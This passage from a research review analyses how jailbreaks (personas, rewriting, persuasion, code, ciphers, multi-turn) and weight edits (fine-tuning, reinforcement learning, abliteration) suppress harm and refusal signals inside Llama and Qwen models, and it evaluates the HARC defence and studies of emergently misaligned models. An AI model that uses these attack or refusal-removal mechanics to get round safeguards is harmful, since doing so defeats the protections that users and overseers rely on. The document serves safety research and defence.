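The rewriting result is puzzling because, if a high refusal signal makes a model refuse, these prompts shouldn't have worked. Chua and colleagues say that jailbreaks succeed by suppressing either signal, but this doesn't explain why a model would comply while its refusal signal is high. Perhaps the refusal direction can't cause a refusal without the harm signal, but Zhao and colleagues made Llama 3 refuse harmless requests just by adding the refusal direction. The refusal signal in PAIR, though high, may also have been too weak to cause a refusal, or it may have reflected something other than refusal.

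The negative harm signal is also hard to interpret. Chua and colleagues attribute it to rewriting that makes a harmful request resemble educational or safety-related content, but it was most negative in the first and last few layers. In the first layers, a model has done little to combine the words into an overall meaning, so the signal there may depend on individual words or on how the prompt ends. This is more likely given earlier evidence that the harmfulness direction depends heavily on the last token of the instruction.

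The results for Qwen2.5 are less clear. In one analysis, the persona and rewritten prompts both had moderate to high harm and refusal signals, although the persona prompts were closer to plain harmful requests. In another analysis, which compares all layers, the harm signal for rewritten prompts was reported as negative in both Llama and Qwen. Only the code attack clearly gave the same result in both models.

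### When the harm signal appears during the answer

Chua and colleagues also measured harm and refusal while the model was writing. They averaged hidden states over the first 32 tokens of three kinds of answer: refusals, harmful answers and ordinary benign answers. To get Llama and Qwen to write harmful answers, they removed the refusal direction. They then computed two new directions, here before scaling them to length 1:

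$$v^{\text{answer}}_{\text{harmful}} = \bar h_{\text{harmful}} - \bar h_{\text{benign}}, \qquad v^{\text{answer}}_{\text{refuse}} = \bar h_{\text{refusal}} - \bar h_{\text{harmful}}$$

The second comparison uses harmful requests on both sides, so it should cancel out much of the effect of harmfulness and leave the difference between refusing and helping.

In both models, the harm signal was strong during answers to the persona and rewriting attacks. In Llama, the rewritten requests seemed harmless at first, but the harm signal appeared once the model was answering. The signal also appeared under the code attack, but more weakly.

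Chua and colleagues conclude that the model "knows what it is producing". Harmful content does seem to be detectable in the hidden states, but their probe, like others that run on answers, may be detecting what the model has already written rather than recognition that the request is harmful.

A weak signal under the code attack doesn't necessarily mean that the model failed to recognize the harm. The researchers computed the directions from answers to plain requests, but a code attack may make the model put the harmful material inside a program. The first 32 tokens of its answer could then differ a lot from the harmful answers the researchers used.

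The refusal signal also became strong during successful persona and rewriting attacks. This is surprising because the researchers defined the signal's direction as pointing from harmful answers toward refusals. One reason may be that they plotted each attack at the token where its signal peaked. The model may briefly move toward refusing and then comply anyway, as when it adds a warning to a harmful answer.

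Chua and colleagues say this refusal signal comes too late to change the course of the answer. That fits the earlier evidence that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens. But most of a long answer is still unwritten after 32 tokens, and earlier experiments made models refuse much later than that by inserting template tokens into a harmful answer. So the recognition is late only relative to the start of the answer, where these models have learned to refuse.

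### Training the two signals together

The *HARC* method tries to make the model refuse whenever either signal appears. For a harmful prompt, it uses the following penalty:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{harmful}} = \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{refuse}})$$

Here $p_{\text{harm}}$ and $p_{\text{refuse}}$ are the cosine similarities between the hidden states and the two directions, and $m$ is 0.5. If a harmful prompt had a harm signal of 0.6 and a refusal signal of 0.1, the penalty would be 0.4, all of it from the weak refusal signal. For a harmless prompt, the penalty applies when either signal is above zero. Training also uses equivalent penalties for the directions measured during the answer.

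Two more loss terms train the model to write refusals and keep its predictions on harmless prompts close to the original model's. The researchers applied the signal penalties to only two to four layers at a time and recomputed the directions every 200 steps, because training gradually changes the hidden states.

They tested the trained models against jailbreaks that used rewriting, persuasion, nested fictional scenes (DeepInception) and code. They call the numbers below attack success rates, but these are average harm scores from GPT-4o, rescaled from 1–5 to 0–1. If every answer received a 2, the result would be 0.25 even though no attack had fully succeeded.

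| Attack | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting | 0.470 → 0.060 | 0.748 → 0.140 |
| Persuasion | 0.655 → 0.010 | 0.728 → 0.040 |
| Nested fiction | 0.245 → 0.010 | 0.637 → 0.010 |
| Code | 0.350 → 0.290 | 0.417 → 0.340 |
| Average | 0.430 → 0.092 | 0.632 → 0.133 |

The average fell by a factor of about 4.7 in both models. Refusals of XSTest's safe questions also fell, from 10.9% to 3.5% for Llama and from 9.1% to 2.6% for Qwen, so the drop in the average didn't come from refusing everything.

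The signal penalties produced only part of the improvement. In a separate comparison on three of the attacks, training Llama to write refusals while keeping its other predictions stable lowered its average score from 0.492 to 0.233, and adding the signal penalties lowered it to 0.120. Qwen's average score fell from 0.631 to 0.400 with the refusal training, and to 0.173 with the penalties added.

The penalty adds one term for each signal, so a model could satisfy it by learning to raise both independently, without making refusal depend on recognizing harm. Still, the result shows that training on these signals can greatly improve resistance to attacks whose prompts weren't in the training data.

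The method helped least against the code attack. Chua and colleagues argue that it strengthens an existing harm signal, so it has little to strengthen when the model treats the input as benign. The low signals they measured fit this explanation. But when they followed their method with preference training, the score for the code attack fell to 0.060 in Llama and 0.190 in Qwen, so the models evidently had some information they could learn to use against this attack. That information may not have been about harm. The models could have learned to refuse requests because of their format, and the tests didn't include harmless requests in the same format to check for this.

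The comparison also tests whether recognition during the answer comes too late to be useful. Llama's average score was 0.120 with only the penalties for the request and 0.113 with only those for the answer. If signals during the answer were useless for preventing harm, we would expect the second version to do worse. But both versions also learned to refuse from the first token, so some of the second version's success may have come from refusing earlier instead of stopping an answer already in progress.

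If an attack hides the harm at the prompt and the signal appears only during the answer, training on the answer should help most. For the code attack on Llama, it did: the answer penalties alone gave a lower score (0.220) than the request penalties alone (0.270). On Qwen, the request penalties gave the lower score (0.270, compared with 0.330 for the answer penalties).

### Ciphers, other languages and long conversations

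There is much less evidence about other attack families. Zhang and colleagues group Base64 and translation into Zulu, which models have limited ability to understand or write, together as encoding attacks. They conclude that models recognize toxic content in jailbreak prompts generally, but the average results they emphasize can't show that this holds for each encoding or language.

Ciphers and translation into a less common language could also differ in whether they hide the harm. The model may have to decode a cipher before it can recognize the harm, and it may do some of that decoding only as it answers. It can process the meaning of a translated request directly if it learned enough of the language in pretraining. The multilingual model in *Decided Upstream, Written Late* had a harm signal that worked across languages, but it refused less reliably in some of them. Translation would then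 mostly stop the refusal, at least in languages the model understands well.

Wu and Wei tested matched pairs, some of them encoded, and their results suggest that encodings don't always remove the harm signal either. Their probes were trained on far more data than was used to compute the directions in *HARC*, so the probes may detect a signal that a simple difference between averages misses.

When a request is spread over several messages, it's unclear where to measure the harm signal. Each message may be harmless on its own, and the last may contain only a small question. A low harm signal at the end of that message could be correct for the message alone, even if the model recognizes the harm in the conversation as a whole. Researchers would need to measure the signal after every turn and compare it with the signal in a harmless conversation that follows the same steps. *HARC* mentions that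 multi-turn attacks have defeated strong defenses based on hidden states, but it doesn't include these attacks in its measurements of harm and refusal.

Some attacks fill the prompt with many examples of a chatbot complying. The examples may themselves be harmful, so a strong harm signal at the end of the prompt could come from them instead of from the final request. A fair test would put a harmless request after the same examples.

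### Comparing the families

The table below combines these results. "During the answer" means the signal while the model writes its first tokens. The refusal signal is the one just before the answer.

| Attack | Harm signal at the prompt | Harm signal during the answer | Refusal signal | Models | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimized suffix | Mostly stays high | Not measured | Falls | Llama 2, Llama 3, Qwen2; hijacking mainly in Gemma 2 | Moderate: interventions support it, but the harm score lacks harmless controls |
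| Persona or template | Stays high in Llama; mixed in Qwen | High | Falls in Llama; less clear in Qwen | Llama 2, 3 and 3.1; Qwen2 and 2.5 | Moderate for Llama, weak for Qwen |
| Persuasion | Negative in 25% to 58% of cases | Not measured | Unclear | Llama 2, Llama 3, Qwen2 | Weak to moderate: some prompts may have become less harmful |
| Iterative rewriting | Negative in Llama; mixed in Qwen | High | Stays high in Llama; moderate to high in Qwen | Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 | Weak: doesn't explain why the model complies |
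| Code | Close to that of harmless requests | Weak to moderate | Close to that of harmless requests | Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 | Moderate: both models agree, but the format may affect the measurement |

Prefill attacks aren't in the table because their words come too late to change either signal before the answer.

In these results, jailbreaks that add text around the request (suffixes, personas and templates) mostly lower the refusal signal. Jailbreaks that change the request itself (persuasion, rewriting and code) often lower the harm signal. The main exception is the template result for Qwen2. This pattern may partly reflect how harmfulness is measured, because researchers compute the harmfulness direction from plain requests, and a reworded request will resemble those less even if the model understands it perfectly.

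The two failure modes that Wei and colleagues proposed explain some of the differences between jailbreaks. Suffixes and personas roughly match the prediction for one of them, competing objectives, because the refusal signal falls while the harm signal mostly remains. Persuasion is often classed under competing objectives too, but it sometimes lowers the harm signal.

The code attack fits mismatched generalization, since both signals are low and the format differs from most refusal training. The attack was also more effective on larger models. Before the *HARC* training, its average harm score was 0.350 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.688 for the 70B version, which makes sense if the attack requires a model to follow the code. But mismatched generalization is compatible with a jailbreak either hiding the harm or only stopping the refusal, and the weak harm signal during the answer suggests that the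 model may recognize some of the harm later. Neither failure mode predicts the rewriting result in Llama, where the harm signal is negative and the refusal signal stays high.

Some of the disagreement between studies probably comes from the choice of layer. In Llama 3.1, the harmfulness and refusal directions are closely aligned around layer 12 and almost perpendicular at layer 27. When the directions are aligned, an attack that lowers one signal will appear to lower the other too. Zhao and colleagues averaged over all layers, while *HARC* uses layer 27 for its main comparison, where the signals are easiest to separate. The same attack could therefore seem to hide the harm in one study and only stop the refusal in the other.

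The token position a researcher measures can also affect the conclusion. A suffix leaves the request's hidden states unchanged but greatly reduces the request's influence at the last template token. A researcher who looks only at that token could conclude that the suffix hides the harm, even though the harm signal is still present a few tokens earlier.

Differences between models are harder to explain. *HARC* compares five model families and describes the harm and refusal directions as more entangled at the prompt in Mistral and Qwen than in Llama and Gemma. If this is also true of Qwen2, templates that suppress refusal would also lower its measured harm signal, which could explain why Latent Guard missed so many of them. However, the same paper reports cosines of only 0.05 to 0.17 between the directions across most of Qwen2.5's layers, which indicates little entanglement. Testing the same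 prompts on both families, with harmless requests in the same templates, would show whether Qwen loses the harm signal or the detector reads it less well.

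## Models made compliant by changing their weights

Anyone who can download a model can undo its safety training by altering its weights, the numbers it learned in training. The altered model answers plain harmful requests, so researchers can give it and the original model exactly the same text. If only one of them recognizes the harm, the alteration must be responsible. Prompt attacks are hard to compare because each one changes the text that the model reads, for example by adding a persona's instructions or by rewriting the request in a way that may make it milder.

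Kabir and Tiganj (2026), in *Different Paths to Harmful Compliance*, compared three ways of doing this to Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B:

- Imitation training (supervised fine-tuning) teaches the model to reproduce harmful answers.
- Reinforcement learning provides no answers to copy. The model writes its own, and a second model rewards the more harmful ones.
- Removal, or "abliteration", edits the weights so that the model can no longer write along the refusal direction. It involves no further training.

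GPT-4o-mini rated the models' answers for harm from 1 to 5. The original Qwen model averaged 1.04 on AdvBench and 1.60 on HEx-PHI, another collection of harmful requests. Its three altered versions averaged between 4.59 and 4.98, and the altered Llama models scored about the same. The six altered models were therefore almost equally compliant, but they differed a lot in other ways.

### Judging the requests they comply with

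Kabir and Tiganj then asked the models to rate the same kinds of requests instead of answering them. Each model rated how clearly a request violated policy, how strongly a safe assistant should refuse it, and how likely a helpful answer was to contain usable harmful guidance. They read each rating from the probabilities the model gave to a set of answer letters, so a badly formatted reply couldn't affect the result.

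In both the Llama and Qwen families, the models trained with reinforcement learning gave about the same ratings as the originals, but the ratings from the models trained by imitation collapsed. After removal, Llama's ratings stayed close to the maximum, while Qwen's fell partway.

The models trained with reinforcement learning are a particularly clear case of models complying with requests they judge harmful. Their prompts contained no attack that could influence the verdict, unlike those in the earlier self-judgment tests. However, the audit covered only harmful requests, so a model that gave every request a high harmfulness rating would also have done well.

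The standard benchmarks that Kabir and Tiganj ran include two that help with this problem. ToxiGen tests whether a model can tell hateful statements about social groups from harmless ones, and GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems.

| Version | ToxiGen, Qwen | ToxiGen, Llama | GSM8K, Qwen | GSM8K, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.4% | 84.9% | 71.3% | 84.6% |
| Reinforcement learning | 82.9% | 76.0% | 69.4% | 81.5% |
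| Removal | 68.4% | 83.0% | 69.4% | 84.2% |
| Imitation | 58.7% | 43.2% | 9.1% | 0.7% |

The ToxiGen scores are mostly consistent with the audit. Reinforcement learning hardly changed Qwen's score but lowered Llama's by 9 percentage points, so Llama may have lost more of its ability to recognize harm than the audit suggests. Removing the refusal direction lowered Qwen's score by 15 points and Llama's by only 2. *HARC* describes harm and refusal as more entangled in Qwen than in Llama, which could explain why the removal also damaged Qwen's judgment.

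The mathematics scores raise a problem for the imitation result because they show that these models had lost much more than their judgment of harm. Llama's score on a coding test also fell from 68.3% to zero, and its score for following instructions fell from 60.3% to 23.6%. A model this damaged may fail the audit because it can't follow the question or choose the right letter.

The audit can't establish Kabir and Tiganj's conclusion that the imitation-trained models lost their internal representation of safety violations. It also doesn't show that imitation training always does this much damage, because the learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the weights, was 100 times higher for imitation than for reinforcement learning. A lower learning rate might have produced an equally compliant model that could still judge whether requests are harmful.

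### Asking the models to reflect first

If an altered model still recognizes harm but no longer acts on it, a reminder to consider harm might make it refuse again. Kabir and Tiganj tested this on the AdvBench requests by adding an instruction to think about safety before replying, including whether refusing was the right response and what harm an answer might do.

They later revised the paper under the title *Behind Harmful Compliance*, and the two versions report different harm scores for this test:

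| Model | Original version of the paper | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reinforcement learning | 4.99 → 1.53 | 5.0 → 1.0 |
| Llama, reinforcement learning | 4.98 → 2.56 | 5.0 → 2.7 |
| Qwen, imitation | 4.54 → 4.29 | 4.8 → 4.1 |
| Llama, imitation | 4.83 → 4.78 | 4.9 → 2.5 |

The Qwen model trained with reinforcement learning became nearly as safe as the original model, while its Llama counterpart improved but still gave some harmful answers. Kabir and Tiganj claim that models trained by imitation barely respond to the instruction. The figures in the paper's first version support this for both families, but the revised figures support it only for Qwen. In those, the score of the Llama model trained by imitation fell by 2.4 points, compared with 2.3 for the one trained with reinforcement learning.

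The difference between 4.78 and 2.5 is large for what seems to be the same test. With only one trained model for each combination of method and family, it's hard to know how much of any result comes from the method. A lower score also may not mean the model refused, because a badly damaged model might respond to the longer prompt with text too muddled to be harmful.

Even in Qwen, the instruction may have worked by suggesting a refusal, since it mentions refusing, rather than by making the model judge the request. Ding and colleagues had models check requests for harm without telling them to refuse, which is a better test of whether judgment affects behavior. Adding the instruction to harmless requests would also help tell the two explanations apart, because a model that only follows the suggestion should refuse those as well.

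The instruction also worked on the models whose refusal direction had been removed, making Qwen moderately safer and Llama much safer. Llama therefore probably has a way to decline that doesn't depend on its main refusal direction. This fits the finding by Wollschläger and colleagues that several directions can control refusal.

### Comparing the altered models internally

Kabir and Tiganj also compared the altered models' hidden states with those of the originals on 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts, using representational similarity analysis (RSA) and centered kernel alignment (CKA). RSA calculates how far apart each pair of prompts is in each model, then compares the two sets of distances. CKA also compares how the models arrange the prompts, but uses a different calculation. Two models can score as similar on either measure even if their individual hidden states differ.

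By both measures, the models trained with reinforcement learning stayed closest to the originals and differed from them mainly in later layers. The models trained by imitation differed most, throughout the network. After removal, Qwen closely resembled the model trained with reinforcement learning except in its deeper layers, while Llama began to differ from the original at a much earlier layer.

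These measures compare everything the hidden states represent, and harm may be only a small part of that. A model could lose its harm signal and still score as very similar to the original, or keep the signal but score as less similar because much else changed. The high similarity of the models trained with reinforcement learning is therefore only indirect evidence that they still recognize harm.

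A more specific measurement is the distance between harmful and harmless prompts along the original model's refusal direction. This distance almost vanished after that direction was removed, as one would expect. Models trained with reinforcement learning kept much more of it than models trained by imitation.

Kabir and Tiganj then tried to restore refusal. For each prompt, they measured how strongly the original and altered models expressed the refusal direction $v$, as $\alpha = h \cdot v$, and moved the altered model's hidden state toward the original value:

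$$h' = h + \lambda\,(\alpha_{\text{original}} - \alpha_{\text{altered}})\,v$$

If the original value were 5 and the altered value were 1, setting $\lambda$ to 1 would add $4v$ and leave the rest of the hidden state unchanged. The researchers tried different layers and values of $\lambda$, and used random directions as a control.

At the best settings, this restored much of the refusal in the models that had undergone removal and some of it in the models trained with reinforcement learning. It had almost no effect on the imitation-trained models.

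Much of the signal was still present in the models trained with reinforcement learning when they complied, so there was less to restore. Their later layers may have learned to respond differently to it, which would fit the finding that these layers changed most. But like the direction Arditi and colleagues found, the remaining signal could represent harm, a tendency to refuse, or both.

Another experiment suggests that reinforcement learning changed something the model uses for all kinds of harmful request. Kabir and Tiganj trained separate models, each on eight requests from a single category, such as deception or violence. The models then complied with harmful requests across 16 categories, with an average harm score of about 4.6. The model trained on privacy violations was the main exception. Zhao and colleagues had earlier found that refusal directions vary less between categories than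 harmfulness directions do. This may help explain why compliance spread across categories, since weakening refusal in one category should then weaken it in the others. A model that had only learned to see one category as harmless would be less likely to comply with the rest.

### When imitation leaves the harm signal in place

Zhao and colleagues also used imitation training to make a model compliant, but found little change in its harm signal. They steered the model away from refusing, collected its compliant answers to harmful requests, and fine-tuned it on between 50 and 400 of these answers. The model began to accept harmful requests that weren't in the training data, but the harm scores of these requests, measured at the end of each one, stayed almost the same regardless of the number of training examples.

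Zhao and colleagues also found a refusal direction in the fine-tuned model. They computed it from the hidden states just before the answer, comparing harmless requests with harmful ones that the model now accepted. Adding this direction still made the model refuse harmless requests, though slightly less often as the number of training examples increased. Because the model accepted both groups of requests, the difference between them couldn't simply reflect whether it was about to refuse. Its hidden states apparently still marked the harmful requests in a way that could trigger refusal when amplified.

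This seems to contradict the collapse that Kabir and Tiganj found after imitation training. They used 64 examples, which is within Zhao and colleagues' range, so the number of examples can't explain the difference. But the two studies measured different things. A model's hidden states may still separate harmful from harmless requests after it can no longer answer a question about them. The harm score may also have stayed the same because the requests still contained the same alarming words.

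The results for the refusal direction are closer to a real conflict, since both studies looked at hidden states. But Kabir and Tiganj measured how much signal remained along the original model's direction, while Zhao and colleagues computed a new direction after fine-tuning. If training moves the signal to a different direction, the first method will miss it, but the second may still find it. Restoring the old direction would also have little effect on a model that now uses another one.

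The source of the training answers may also matter. Zhao and colleagues trained the model on answers it had written itself, as reinforcement learning also does. Because a model can already write such answers, learning them may change it less than learning answers from elsewhere, and so may leave more of its harm recognition intact. To test this, researchers could train one model on its own harmful answers and another on answers from a different source, using the same learning rate. They could then run the audit on both models, including harmless requests, and train a new probe on each.

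### Models that describe themselves as harmful

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave harmfully on unrelated subjects, even when the training data contains no harmful requests. This effect is called emergent misalignment. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, tested whether such models recognize that their behavior has changed.

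In one study, researchers fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on either 800 wrong answers to trivia questions or 6,000 examples of insecure code. They then tried to reverse the effect of this training by fine-tuning the same models on correct answers or secure code.

To measure harmfulness, they gave each model 320 provocative prompts, sampled ten answers to each, and kept the most harmful. GPT-4.1 rated these answers. To measure self-description, they asked each model in four ways whether it was harmless or harmful: as a choice between the two words, as a number, as agreement with a statement, and as a choice of language for answering an unrelated question. The models saw no examples of their own behavior. Each cell in the table gives measured harmfulness followed by the model's own rating, both on a scale from 0 to 1.

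| Training stage | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.07 / 0.00 | 0.08 / 0.00 | 0.07 / 0.06 |
| Wrong trivia answers | 0.80 / 0.64 | 0.60 / 0.59 | 0.73 / 0.63 |
| Then correct answers | 0.18 / 0.00 | 0.52 / 0.26 | 0.60 / 0.17 |
| Insecure code | 0.41 / 0.59 | 0.56 / 0.24 | 0.21 / 0.27 |
| Then secure code | 0.17 / 0.08 | 0.32 / 0.31 | 0.23 / 0.31 |

Across all 15 models, the rank correlation between harmfulness and self-assessment was 0.79. The full-size model's self-ratings rose and fell with its behavior, but the smaller models' ratings were less consistent. After training on correct trivia answers, GPT-4.1 nano was still very harmful but rated itself as much less harmful. Training on secure code made GPT-4.1 mini less harmful, but it rated itself as more harmful.

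Vaugrante and colleagues acknowledge that a model may learn to describe itself as misaligned without introspection. For example, if fine-tuning makes a model act like a malicious character, the model may describe itself as harmful because such a character would. It could do this without recognizing the harm in any particular request.

Kabir and Tiganj's reinforcement-learned Qwen model recognized harmful requests in the audit, but when they asked about its general behavior, it didn't describe itself as more compliant than a typical safe assistant. The reinforcement-learned Llama model did, but so did the original Llama, which refused almost everything, so this answer wasn't evidence of self-knowledge.

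How a model describes itself also depends on its training data. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5 32B separately on six kinds of harmful data and asked each resulting model whether a description of an aligned AI or a misaligned AI fitted it better. The models trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme sports advice chose the misaligned description 96% to 100% of the time. Those trained on insecure code, security advice or legal advice always chose the aligned one. Yet in ten attempts at each test question, these three models gave at least one harmful answer to 65%, 97% and 92% of the questions, respectively.

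Another test by Weckauff and colleagues comes closer to measuring whether a model recognizes a particular answer as harmful. They showed each model one of its own answers beside an artificial alternative and asked which it was more likely to have written. The model trained on risky financial advice chose its own answer 99% of the time when that answer was very harmful, but did no better than chance when it was fairly harmless. The insecure-code model chose 97% of its fairly harmless answers but only 14% of its very harmful ones.

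These two models described themselves in opposite ways, but the choices of both depended strongly on how harmful an answer was, so both apparently distinguished harmful answers from harmless ones. However, they may have been responding to tone or some other difference between the answers.

When Weckauff and colleagues asked the models to rate their own answers for harm, all of them rated harmful answers too low and harmless ones too high. They did only slightly better when rating an answer they had already written than when predicting the rating before writing the answer. The models that described themselves as misaligned made the same errors as those that described themselves as aligned.
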